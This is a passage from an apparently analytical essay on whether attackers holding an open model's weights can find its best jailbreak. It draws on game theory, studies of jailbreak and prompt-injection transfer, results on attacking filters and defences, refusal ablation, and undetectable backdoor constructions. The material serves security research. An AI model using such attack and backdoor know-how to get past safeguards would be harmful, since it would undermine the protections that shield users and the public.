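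The final weights alone reveal some of their training history. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn. These markers appear only in the later stages of training, and the model responded with a request and an answer in the style of those stages. Many of these outputs closely matched real training examples. One was an arithmetic question that differed from the original mainly in its wrong answer options. Ordinary text matching would have missed it, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that such matching undercounts the copied examples at least tenfold. They could compare the outputs with the training data only because Ai2 had published it. Their examples came from all of the later training, including mathematics, so the study doesn't show how much safety data an attacker could recover.

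### What the recipe reveals without the weights

An attacker might instead know a model's training history but not its weights. If he could predict from the training recipe which jailbreaks would work, publishing the weights would add little. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much it would add for models with 1 billion parameters. They took base models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave two copies of each the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and they calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt. They then compared these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise.

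| What the two models share | Correlation | Same best attack template | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| The pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | | 58.7% |

All the pairs had the same kind of safety training. The study compared 91 templates, each a standard wrapping for a harmful request.

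Most of the difference comes from the pretraining run, and changing the data as well lowers the correlation only a little further. Chang and colleagues also repeated one run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Models built on these runs correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic grow during training. This strengthens the earlier argument that attackers can't work out the weights from the recipe, since even someone who repeated the whole training run with the same random numbers would get a model with noticeably different weaknesses.

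An attacker who has only the recipe can still predict fairly well which prompts will work. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run of the same data. He could train his own model and use the prompts that break it, which would usually work on the target too. He needs the actual weights, or at least a copy of the base model, to find the attack that works best. The recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts break it. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in overall failure rate, the run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%.

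Given the correlation of 0.984, if a developer publishes a base model but keeps the safety-trained version private, anyone who could reproduce the safety training on the public base would get a model with almost the same weaknesses as the private one. They would need the safety data, which developers rarely publish.

These results come from small models. The pattern was similar at 150 and 300 million parameters and with a second set of safety data, but nobody has repeated the comparison on models as large as those companies deploy, where each run costs far more. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the estimated average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed a clear difference between sharing a run and sharing only the data.

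### Instructions and filters in a deployment

The sufficiency argument fails for an outsider even if he has unlimited computing power. Let θ′ be the weights that a company actually runs, c its instructions to the model, and g the probability that its filters let a prompt and reply through. The chance that suffix s gets him a useful answer to request x is

P(success) = Σ p_θ′(y | c, x, s) · g(x, s, y), summed over every useful answer y

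To find the best suffix, he would need θ′, c and g, but the download gives him only θ. He can learn about the rest only by querying the service, where the company may notice him.

Yang and colleagues list several kinds of filter that a company can put around a model. Some look for text that a language model finds very improbable, some watch for unusual shifts in attention or activations, and some use a second language model as a judge. For models that act through tools, a company can also restrict what the tools may do, so that a successful injection causes less harm. An invented example shows how a filter can change the best attack:

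| Suffix | Works on the download | Passes the filter when it works | Works on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, gibberish | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Q, ordinary prose | 40% | 90% | 36% |

An outsider who tests both on his own copy chooses P, which is the worse choice by a wide margin.

Hidden instructions alone may give less protection. In prompt injection, an attacker usually doesn't know the rest of the prompt, so Yang and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that would work regardless. They searched along the checkpoints using ten prompts and found a suffix that worked on 75.3% of 198 new prompts against Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, and on 40% of prompts from a different dataset. GCG on the final weights found none that worked. The same suffix also worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of both Llama and the defence. Suffixes from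 Mistral and Qwen models never did. An outsider with a close relative of the target can thus often succeed without seeing c or θ′. But these tests had no filter, and a filter for improbable text might have caught many of the suffixes.

The outsider may not know which open model a service uses. Chang and colleagues found that a model's pattern of failures acts as a fingerprint. With 50 random jailbreak prompts, they matched a model to the right pretraining run out of 75 about 98% of the time. However, the two models in each match differed only in the order of their safety examples, and a company's own retraining or filtering could make matching less reliable. Sending dozens of jailbreak prompts, many times each, would also be easy to notice.

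### Commitment that is only partly visible

A hidden filter affects the defender's position as well as the attacker's. She may gain from committing to a choice, but only if the follower can see it. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, analyses a leader whose choices are partly visible. He sorts her options into groups, and the follower can tell the groups apart but not the options within a group. His example has four rows:

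| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, her best row in both columns. The follower answers B, and she gets 2. If he sees her exact row, she does best to commit to b. He then answers A, and she gets 6. She can get 6.5 by committing to a and b with equal probability, provided he breaks the tie in her favour.

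If the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d, the leader can no longer benefit from b, because he knows that she would secretly switch to a. Neither c nor d is always better for her, since c gives a higher payoff against A and d gives a higher payoff against B. In Conitzer's solution, she plays a and d half the time each, and the follower plays A and B half the time each. His average payoff is one half from either column, so he has no reason to change. Her average payoff is 4.5 from a and 2.5 from d, for an overall average of 3.5. Since c would also give her 2.5, she has no reason to switch secretly from d to c.

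The example fits a company that publishes a model and also hosts it. Let a and b be one set of weights without and with a filter, and c and d another set without and with one. In column A the outsider leaves the service alone, and in column B he attacks it. In these payoffs he prefers to attack when there is no filter and to stay away when there is one. The company always prefers him to stay away.

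Conitzer's figure of 3.5 assumes that the follower learns only how often the leader uses each group, as an attacker does by watching patrols. But an outsider who has the published file knows which weights the company chose. If the company publishes the first set, the outsider infers that there is no filter and attacks, and the company gets 2. If it publishes the second set, the two sides play a simultaneous-move game over the filter. The company uses the filter half the time, the outsider attacks half the time, and the company gets 2.5.

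| What the follower learns | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The published weights | 2.5 |
| How often she uses each set of weights | 3.5 |
| The weights and whether there is a filter | 6 |
| How often she uses each of the four rows | 6.5 |

If this company keeps the filter secret, it gets less than half of what it could, because an outsider who can't see the filter isn't deterred by it. The company could recover most of the loss by making the filter's existence obvious, for instance by visibly blocking some requests, but it shouldn't necessarily publish the filter itself. Conitzer proves that a leader is never worse off when the follower can distinguish more of her options, but in his model the follower learns only the probabilities. An outsider with an exact copy of a filter could test suffixes against it in private and would discover that Q beats P.

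How much a hidden component matters depends heavily on the payoffs. Conitzer constructs games in which the leader gets almost the maximum when the follower can distinguish all her options, and almost nothing when just two of them look alike. In randomly generated games, the leader got most of the value of commitment once the follower could distinguish two groups of options. Seeing the weights would be enough for most purposes if model releases resembled those random games, but there is no particular reason to think they do.

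The model also has a single leader who chooses both the weights and the filter. In most open releases, a developer chooses the weights, and many other companies later decide whether to add filters. Those companies have different costs and concerns from the developer's, and some will leave filters out, so the developer can't treat the filter as part of its commitment.

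## Why complete access does not give the attacker the best attack

An operator can compute how the model responds to any text he tries, but to satisfy the best-response condition he also has to know which text to try. The weights determine which text that is, but working it out from them may be beyond any computer.

### How much a failed search shows

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token suffixes is

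32,000²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹⁰

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard GCG run as 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 suffixes. If 256,000 randomly chosen suffixes all failed, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 85,000 suffixes works, but as many as 10⁸⁵ could still work. GCG searches better than chance, so its failure is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that no suffix works. On one defended Llama model, GCG failed in most of the cases where Yang and colleagues found an attack by following the training checkpoints.

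A huge number of possible attacks doesn't by itself make the best one hard to find. A road map contains astronomically many routes between two cities, but a navigation program finds the shortest one in moments. Some method might likewise find the best attack quickly from a network's weights, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any method could do this for every network.

### Why verification is hard

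The reachability problem is to decide whether any allowed input to a network produces an output of a given kind. For a safety-trained model, the inputs might be all texts up to some length and the outputs harmful answers. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always find one quickly.

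The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement and is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Small pieces of network then do the logic:

not(x) = 1 − x

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The second piece gives 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. A final unit adds up the results. A puzzle with 100 conditions of this form has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output 100. Someone who builds this network chooses every weight and may still not know whether such an input exists.

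ReLU units cause the difficulty. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without them, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so k units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. Approximation doesn't always help either. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest change to an input that fools a network of n units. For one way of measuring that change, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum (about 14 for a million units) unless every NP-complete problem can be solved efficiently.

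Language models are transformers, a more complicated kind of network. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any text makes a transformer return a chosen verdict. No algorithm can decide this in every case for idealised transformers with no limit on the length of the text. An algorithm does exist if the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed number of digits, as they do in a real computer, but no algorithm for the general problem is always fast.

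These theorems rule out a general method that takes any network's weights and quickly returns the best attack. An operator who finds an attack that works 80% of the time therefore has no general way to tell whether a better one exists. But the theorems concern whole classes of networks, and a particular released model may be an easy case, as many models in the experiments above were.

The developer has the harder task because proving that a model has no weakness means ruling out every text, while one working suffix proves that it has one. Exact verification software can do this for some small networks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these tools don't yet scale to larger ones, but that checks of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Faster tools compute bounds on the output instead, but according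 to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), the errors in these bounds build up across a transformer's attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

### Attackers with more and less access

If complete access led attackers to the best attack, those who used the weights should do better than those who didn't. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with attack success rates originally reported as near zero. For each defence, they chose from four kinds of attack the ones they expected to work best.

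| Attack | What guides it | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (GCG) | gradients | 1 | 96% success |
| Reinforcement learning | replies and token probabilities | 4 | 98–100% on three; bypassed the fourth |
| Automated search | replies, and scores from any filter | 8 | 71% to over 95% |
| Human attackers | the model's visible reasoning and actions | 8 | broke all eight |

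In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes prompts and is trained on how well they work. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. More than 500 people competed as attackers for $20,000 in prizes.

The gradient-based attack had the most access but did not do best. It was tested against only one defence, an optimised set of instructions called RPO, and reinforcement learning did slightly better against that defence. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%, although the humans had only limited information about their targets.

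These results are weak evidence that access doesn't matter. The difference between 96% and 98% on one defence is too small to rank two methods, and the 100% counts a success by any competitor. An operator can also use every method an outsider can, so having the weights never makes the operator's best attack worse. The results do suggest that gradients added little to text attacks in 2025. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

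Knowing how a defence worked did help in one case, against MELON. This defence runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The automated search got past it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with a full description. An attacker would get such a description from a paper or documentation, not from the model's weights.

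### Backdoors in visible weights

Cryptography can provably hide an attack from someone who can read every weight. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a model's output by slightly changing the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. In this example the company is the attacker, and the bank has the weights and is trying to find the backdoor.

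Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds such a check to the model, and if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the output. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the check, but he can't use it. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, he would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. With white-box access, he can learn that an attack exists and test any candidate, but he has no feasible way to find one that works.

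The second construction hides the backdoor itself, even from someone who has both the weights and the training data. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and random weights in the first layer. In one version, the network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of each cosine, which reverses the classification. No efficient algorithm can tell the two networks apart if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A similar construction for ReLU networks assumes that no efficient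 algorithm can detect a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

Hiding a backdoor doesn't stop other people from finding attacks that are just as good. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that an attacker without the key can do better than the key itself in the lattice-based construction. Their own construction rules this out for a class of deep networks. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The key is a vector z that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. They define its strength as

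(smallest output difference an efficient attacker can find between two inputs) / (largest output difference between any x and x + z)

If the strength is above 1, the key allows something that no efficient attacker can match. In this construction, the strength grows exponentially with the amount of compression. But an attacker with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility, and the strength would then be at most 1. Both attackers see the same weights and differ only in computing power.

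### From small networks to language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They assume that even honest developers scramble their models before release with indistinguishability obfuscation. This cryptographic technique makes programs unreadable, but it is still far too slow for practical use. For language models, the method also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical.

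Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to modern image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish their backdoored model from a clean model whose weights have had random noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training doesn't naturally produce such a noisy model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their own backdoor is undetectable.

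*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors planted through ordinary training data can't offer this kind of protection. If a trainer can install a secret rule just by labelling examples, anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and unrecoverable. The proof doesn't cover trainers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the weights alone don't provide.

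Safety training is closer to Kaneko's case than to the cryptographic ones, because developers teach refusals through examples and normally don't want to hide a weakness (though some train models to mislead attackers). The cryptographic theorems prove that someone can see a model's weights without knowing its behaviour, but they don't show that the weaknesses of an ordinary safety-trained model are hard to find.

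### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The 2022 paper suggests averaging the model's outputs over many slightly randomised copies of the input. This works only if the random changes are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who expects this defence can make the trigger larger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trainer can also corrupt the model's answers for every input near the one he cares about, so that averaging gives the wrong answer too.

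They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to find them. If a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, a user can still compute x + y reliably. The user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of error, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is almost always right. An attacker gains nothing by planting an error at x + y, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

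The method depends on knowing something about the correct answers, here that u cancels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain functions of true-or-false inputs. Good answers to open-ended requests have no obvious structure of this kind. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who only has to recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. They show that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, provided the backdoor changes few enough other answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also show that none exists for computer circuits in general.

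An operator can also remove refusals by directional ablation, without finding the best suffix. The difficulty of finding the best prompt therefore protects a developer mainly against outsiders.

### The best attacker over a model's useful life

Real attackers fall short of the best response, but there is a good reason to plan as if they didn't: released weights stay the same while attackers improve. Let Bₜ be the success rate of the best attack that anyone has found by year t, and B* that of the best possible attack. An attack that works on a fixed copy keeps working, so

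B₁ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₃ ≤ … ≤ B*

If the chance that someone finds a way past the safeguards is 20% a year, the chance that somebody has done so after five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Repairs can't lower this chance for copies that operators already have. Attackers also share what they find, and their search methods improve, so the safeguards have to withstand the best attacker who will ever try the model while it is still useful.

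Security researchers use a similar standard. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how long it takes to break. They accept a defence that rests on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not one that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day.

It follows from the argument that attacks get better, but not that they reach B*. For example, if a model has a signature-based backdoor, an attacker with complete access may still be unable to use it for as long as the cryptography holds. If we assume a perfect attacker, we count that backdoor as a weakness even though only the key's owner could exploit it.

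Attackers also have deadlines. Someone with a week to spend this year can only use the methods available now, and better ones may arrive after most people have lost interest in the model. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Year | Attempts | Success rate of the best known attack | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| 3 | 50 | 90% | 45 |

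Even if everybody uses the best known attack, only 295 attempts succeed. A developer who assumes a 90% success rate from the start expects 1,215. This overestimate matters if harm grows with the number of successes, as it does with fraud. If one success could cause a catastrophe, whether anyone ever succeeds matters most, and an attack found in the third year is nearly as bad as one found in the first.

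An old model keeps its capabilities, but over time it may add less to what attackers can already do. Once a newer model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, an attacker gains little by breaking the old one. Some help also goes out of date, such as instructions for exploiting a software flaw that everyone has since fixed. Permanent availability is therefore a stronger reason to plan for a perfect attacker when the dangerous knowledge stays useful and attackers have no easier way to get it.

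### Followers who choose imperfectly

Game theorists can also drop the assumption of a perfect follower. The most common replacement is quantal response, which *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) traces to the economists McKelvey and Palfrey and describes as widely used in security games. The follower is more likely to choose options with higher payoffs, but he sometimes chooses worse ones:

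P(a | θ) = exp(λ U_A(θ, a)) / Σ exp(λ U_A(θ, a′)), summed over every option a′ in A

The number λ measures how reliably he picks the better option. At λ = 0, he chooses at random and ignores the leader completely (*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, 2025). As λ grows, he approaches the best response. The formula gives each option a definite probability, so the game no longer needs a rule for ties. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proves that, as λ grows, the leader's payoff approaches its value against a perfect follower, provided she can get arbitrarily close to that value with commitments that leave the follower a single best reply.

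The invented example from the first section shows how much λ can matter. Prompt search succeeded 60% of the time against model A and 10% against model B, and retraining succeeded 70% and 90% of the time. With the attacker's payoff equal to his chance of success, the formula gives:

| λ | Attackers who retrain A | Success against A | Attackers who retrain B | Success against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
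| 0 | 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| 5 | 62% | 66% | 98% | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |

Model B is better if λ is below about 1, and model A is better above that. A developer who doesn't know λ can still rely on the worst-case bound of 70% for model A. If attackers learn from one another, λ will probably rise after release, which is another reason to prefer A.

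Quantal response works well for a choice between a few known methods, but badly for a choice between suffixes. Suppose exactly one of the 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ suffixes works, with a payoff of 1, and the rest have a payoff of 0. The attacker would choose the working suffix half the time only if λ were about 207. At λ = 5, where he almost always makes the right choice against model B, his chance of picking it is about 1 in 10⁸⁸. Real attackers follow a search procedure and stop when their time runs out, rather than choosing from a list of all possible suffixes. A more realistic model would let the attacker choose among procedures, with payoffs based on how often each one finds a working attack in the time he has.

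## Why release takes away the defender's option to randomise

An attacker with the weights knows which model he is attacking, even if he is bad at searching for its weaknesses. Airport police deny their opponents this certainty by choosing each day's patrols at random. Training a language model also involves many random choices, but publishing the weights reveals the results to everyone.

### Hiding the draw

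In the two-by-two game from the first section, the leader gets 2 by committing to D. Conitzer shows that she can do better with a mixed strategy. Suppose she commits to playing U 49% of the time and D 51% of the time, and the follower knows these probabilities but not which row will come up. R pays him 1 if she plays D, and L pays him 1 if she plays U, so he prefers R. Her average payoff is then

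0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49

The closer she moves to an even split, the closer she gets to 2.5.

If she makes the same random draw but he sees the result before he moves, she again gets 1 from U and 2 from D. Her average falls to 1.51, so she would do better to play D every time. She can therefore average at most 2 from any random choice he sees before moving.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games, committing to a mixed strategy pays the leader at least as much as the simultaneous-move game would. The main idea is simple. She can commit to the probabilities she would have used in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to them. (Ties complicate the proof, and most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.)

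This guarantee doesn't cover a leader who has to reveal her actual choice. In rock-paper-scissors, you can announce that you will play each option a third of the time without giving your opponent an advantage, but if you announce that you will play rock, your opponent can play paper and win.

### A weight file is the result of a draw

A developer's training recipe uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to order the data, so it defines a probability distribution over the models she might end up with. If attackers knew only the recipe, she would have something like a mixed commitment. Let u(θ, a) be the success rate of attack a against model θ, and let E stand for the average over the models the recipe could produce. Then

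max over a of E[u(θ, a)] ≤ E[max over a of u(θ, a)]

On the left, the attacker has to choose one attack for all the models training might have produced, while on the right he sees θ first and chooses an attack for that model. He can't do worse on the right, because he could always use the same attack for every θ. How much better he does depends on how much the models' weaknesses vary between training runs.

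Publishing the weights lets attackers see which model the developer chose, so training ten models and publishing one at random doesn't help her. She should publish the one that does best against its own worst attack. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that followers in practice more often see a leader's realised action than her mixed strategy, and a published weight file is a clear example. A company that keeps its weights private hides the result of its training run, at least until outsiders learn enough from the model's answers.

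### The minimax theorem

Hiding the draw matters most in zero-sum games. Let u be the leader's payoff, s and a single choices by the leader and the follower, and σ and τ their mixed strategies. For games with finitely many choices, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over σ of [min over a of u(σ, a)] = min over τ of [max over s of u(s, τ)]

The left side is what the leader can guarantee herself if she announces her probabilities first and the other player replies. The right side is what she can get if he announces his first and she replies. Since the two are equal, neither player loses anything by announcing first.

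The equality can fail if the players have to make single, visible choices. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, both sides of the equation are 0 when the players can randomise secretly. If the first mover must reveal her choice, the left side becomes −1 and the right side becomes 1. In a zero-sum game, the order of moves matters only when the first mover can't hide the result of her randomisation.

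Conitzer adds that a computer can efficiently find the leader's best probabilities from a table of payoffs. For a language model, that table would need a row for every model the developer could train and a column for every text an attacker could type.

### Two classifiers that are safer together

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how much hidden randomness helps the defender. A classifier must label points on a line. Half of the points lie at 0 and have the label "minus". A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these have the label "plus". The attacker may move each point by up to 1 before the classifier sees it. The adversarial risk is the share of points that the classifier then gets wrong.

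The defender has two classifiers:

- f₁ answers "plus" to the left of −½ and "minus" everywhere else.
- f₂ answers "plus" to the right of ½ and "minus" everywhere else.

Without an attacker, f₁ and f₂ each get one of the outer groups wrong, for a risk of ¼. An attacker who knows he faces f₁ moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. He leaves the points at +1 alone because f₁ already gets them wrong. f₁ now gets every point wrong, so its adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, the adversarial risk of f₂ is also 1.

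Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between f₁ and f₂ for each answer, and keeps the result secret. Moving a point from 0 to −1 fools only f₁, and moving it to +1 fools only f₂.

| Points | Share of all points | Attacker's best move | Chance of a wrong answer | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | ½ | to −1 or to +1 | ½ | ¼ |
| At −1 and +1 | ½ | to 0 | 1 | ½ |

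The mixture has a risk of ¾, although each classifier alone has a risk of 1. If the attacker saw the result of the coin flip before moving the points, the risk would go back to 1.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into a general formula:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

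The matching penny gap of a point is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool when he targets each one separately, minus the largest share that he can fool with a single move. For the points at 0, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. For the outer points it is 0, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. The average gap is ¼, which accounts for the fall from 1 to ¾. The gap also equals what an attacker gains by seeing which classifier the defender drew.

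### The deterministic, randomised and dual games

Meunier and colleagues compare three versions of the game by the risk that results when both sides play as well as they can:

D ≤ V_rand ≤ V_det

V_det is the value of the deterministic game, in which the defender picks one classifier and the attacker sees it before responding. In the example, where the defender can choose only f₁ or f₂, V_det is 1.

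V_rand is the value of the randomised game. The defender picks a probability for each classifier, and the attacker sees those probabilities but not which classifier is drawn. V_rand can't exceed V_det, because the defender can still choose a single classifier by giving it all the probability. Here V_rand is ¾.

D is the value of the dual game, in which the attacker moves first, without seeing the classifier, and the defender replies. It can't exceed V_rand, because the attacker has less information. If he always moved the points at 0 to +1, the defender would choose f₁, reducing her risk to ½. He does better by tossing his own coin for each of those points, which gives either classifier a risk of ¾. Meunier and colleagues prove under fairly general conditions that D and V_rand are equal, which extends the minimax theorem to this setting.

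An operator who attacks a released model without altering it is playing the deterministic game, because he sees the one θ that was released and chooses his attack in response. The difference between V_det and V_rand, ¼ in the example, is how much worse the developer does because it cannot hide which θ it drew.

How much she loses by not randomising depends on which models she could have published. Suppose a third rule outputs "plus" only when f₁ and f₂ both do. They never both do, so this rule always outputs "minus", and its risk is ½ whatever the attacker tries, which is lower than the mixture's. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that when there are only two labels, some fixed way of combining the votes of a mixture's members always does at least as well as drawing one member at random.

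The language-model equivalent would be a release containing two models and a rule to refuse whenever either refuses. A prompt that fools only one model would fail every time. But the pair would also refuse every harmless request that either model refuses, and running both doubles the computation. It's also unclear how far the theorem applies here, since a language model chooses among a vast number of answers. A follow-up, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025), describes the two-label results as offering "only limited insights" into tasks with more labels.

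### Randomised defences for image classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied random mixtures of image classifiers facing an attacker who is penalised slightly for the changes he makes. They proved that the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium in which each side makes one fixed choice, and that a suitable mixture beats any single classifier. An attack designed to work on every classifier is never the best attack on a particular one, so an attacker gains by knowing which he faces. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their mixture of two networks classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained against attacks.

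Two teams broke this defence in 2022. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain what was wrong with it. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two classifiers, and let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing helps only if q is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. If so, an even split is best, with a risk of

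½ (η₁ + η₂ − q)

For f₁ and f₂ this gives ½ (1 + 1 − ½) = ¾, as before. In the defence by Pinot and colleagues, attackers could fool the second network on every image, so the two risks differed widely and mixing was unlikely to help.

A random mixture of M classifiers, each with risk η, has a risk of at least η/M. Real mixtures stay far above that limit because an attack on one network usually works on others too. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% for one network to 52.1% for a random choice among four. Another method, which runs all four networks every time and combines their outputs, reached almost the same accuracy without randomness, so hidden randomness mainly saved computing time here. A developer could have published the four networks with a fixed rule for combining them.

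In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) advise against randomness in defences that attackers can inspect. They took three defences that add random noise to an image and replaced the noise with a fixed pattern. One defence worked about as well as before, and another did once it combined about five noisy copies of each image. The third classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but it recovered fully when it cycled through three patterns. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to draw the random numbers in advance and take a majority vote over the resulting predictions, with little loss of performance. A developer could publish those numbers with the weights.

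Lucas and colleagues also point out that randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying. A fixed classifier gives the same answer to an altered image every time, but a randomised one that is right with probability p is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless p is 1.

### Randomness in language models

Because language models usually sample their outputs, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. This randomness gives no protection against an operator, who runs the sampling on his own machine and can repeat it or choose the tokens himself. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, he has a 64% chance of at least one answer in 20 tries and a 99% chance in 100. An outsider can't control the sampling, so for a single attempt it is a real mixed strategy. The outsider can also try again, but the company may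 notice.

Other defences add randomness around the model. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, describes one by Robey and colleagues that makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters in each copy at random, and combines the model's responses. It relies on adversarial prompts often failing when their spelling changes slightly. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) classes this as a defence that acts on the prompt before it reaches the model. A host can run it for every user, but an operator who runs the released weights will leave it out. The theory of randomised defences doesn't apply to this operator, who controls any random draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier except the draw, which he can neither see nor manipulate.

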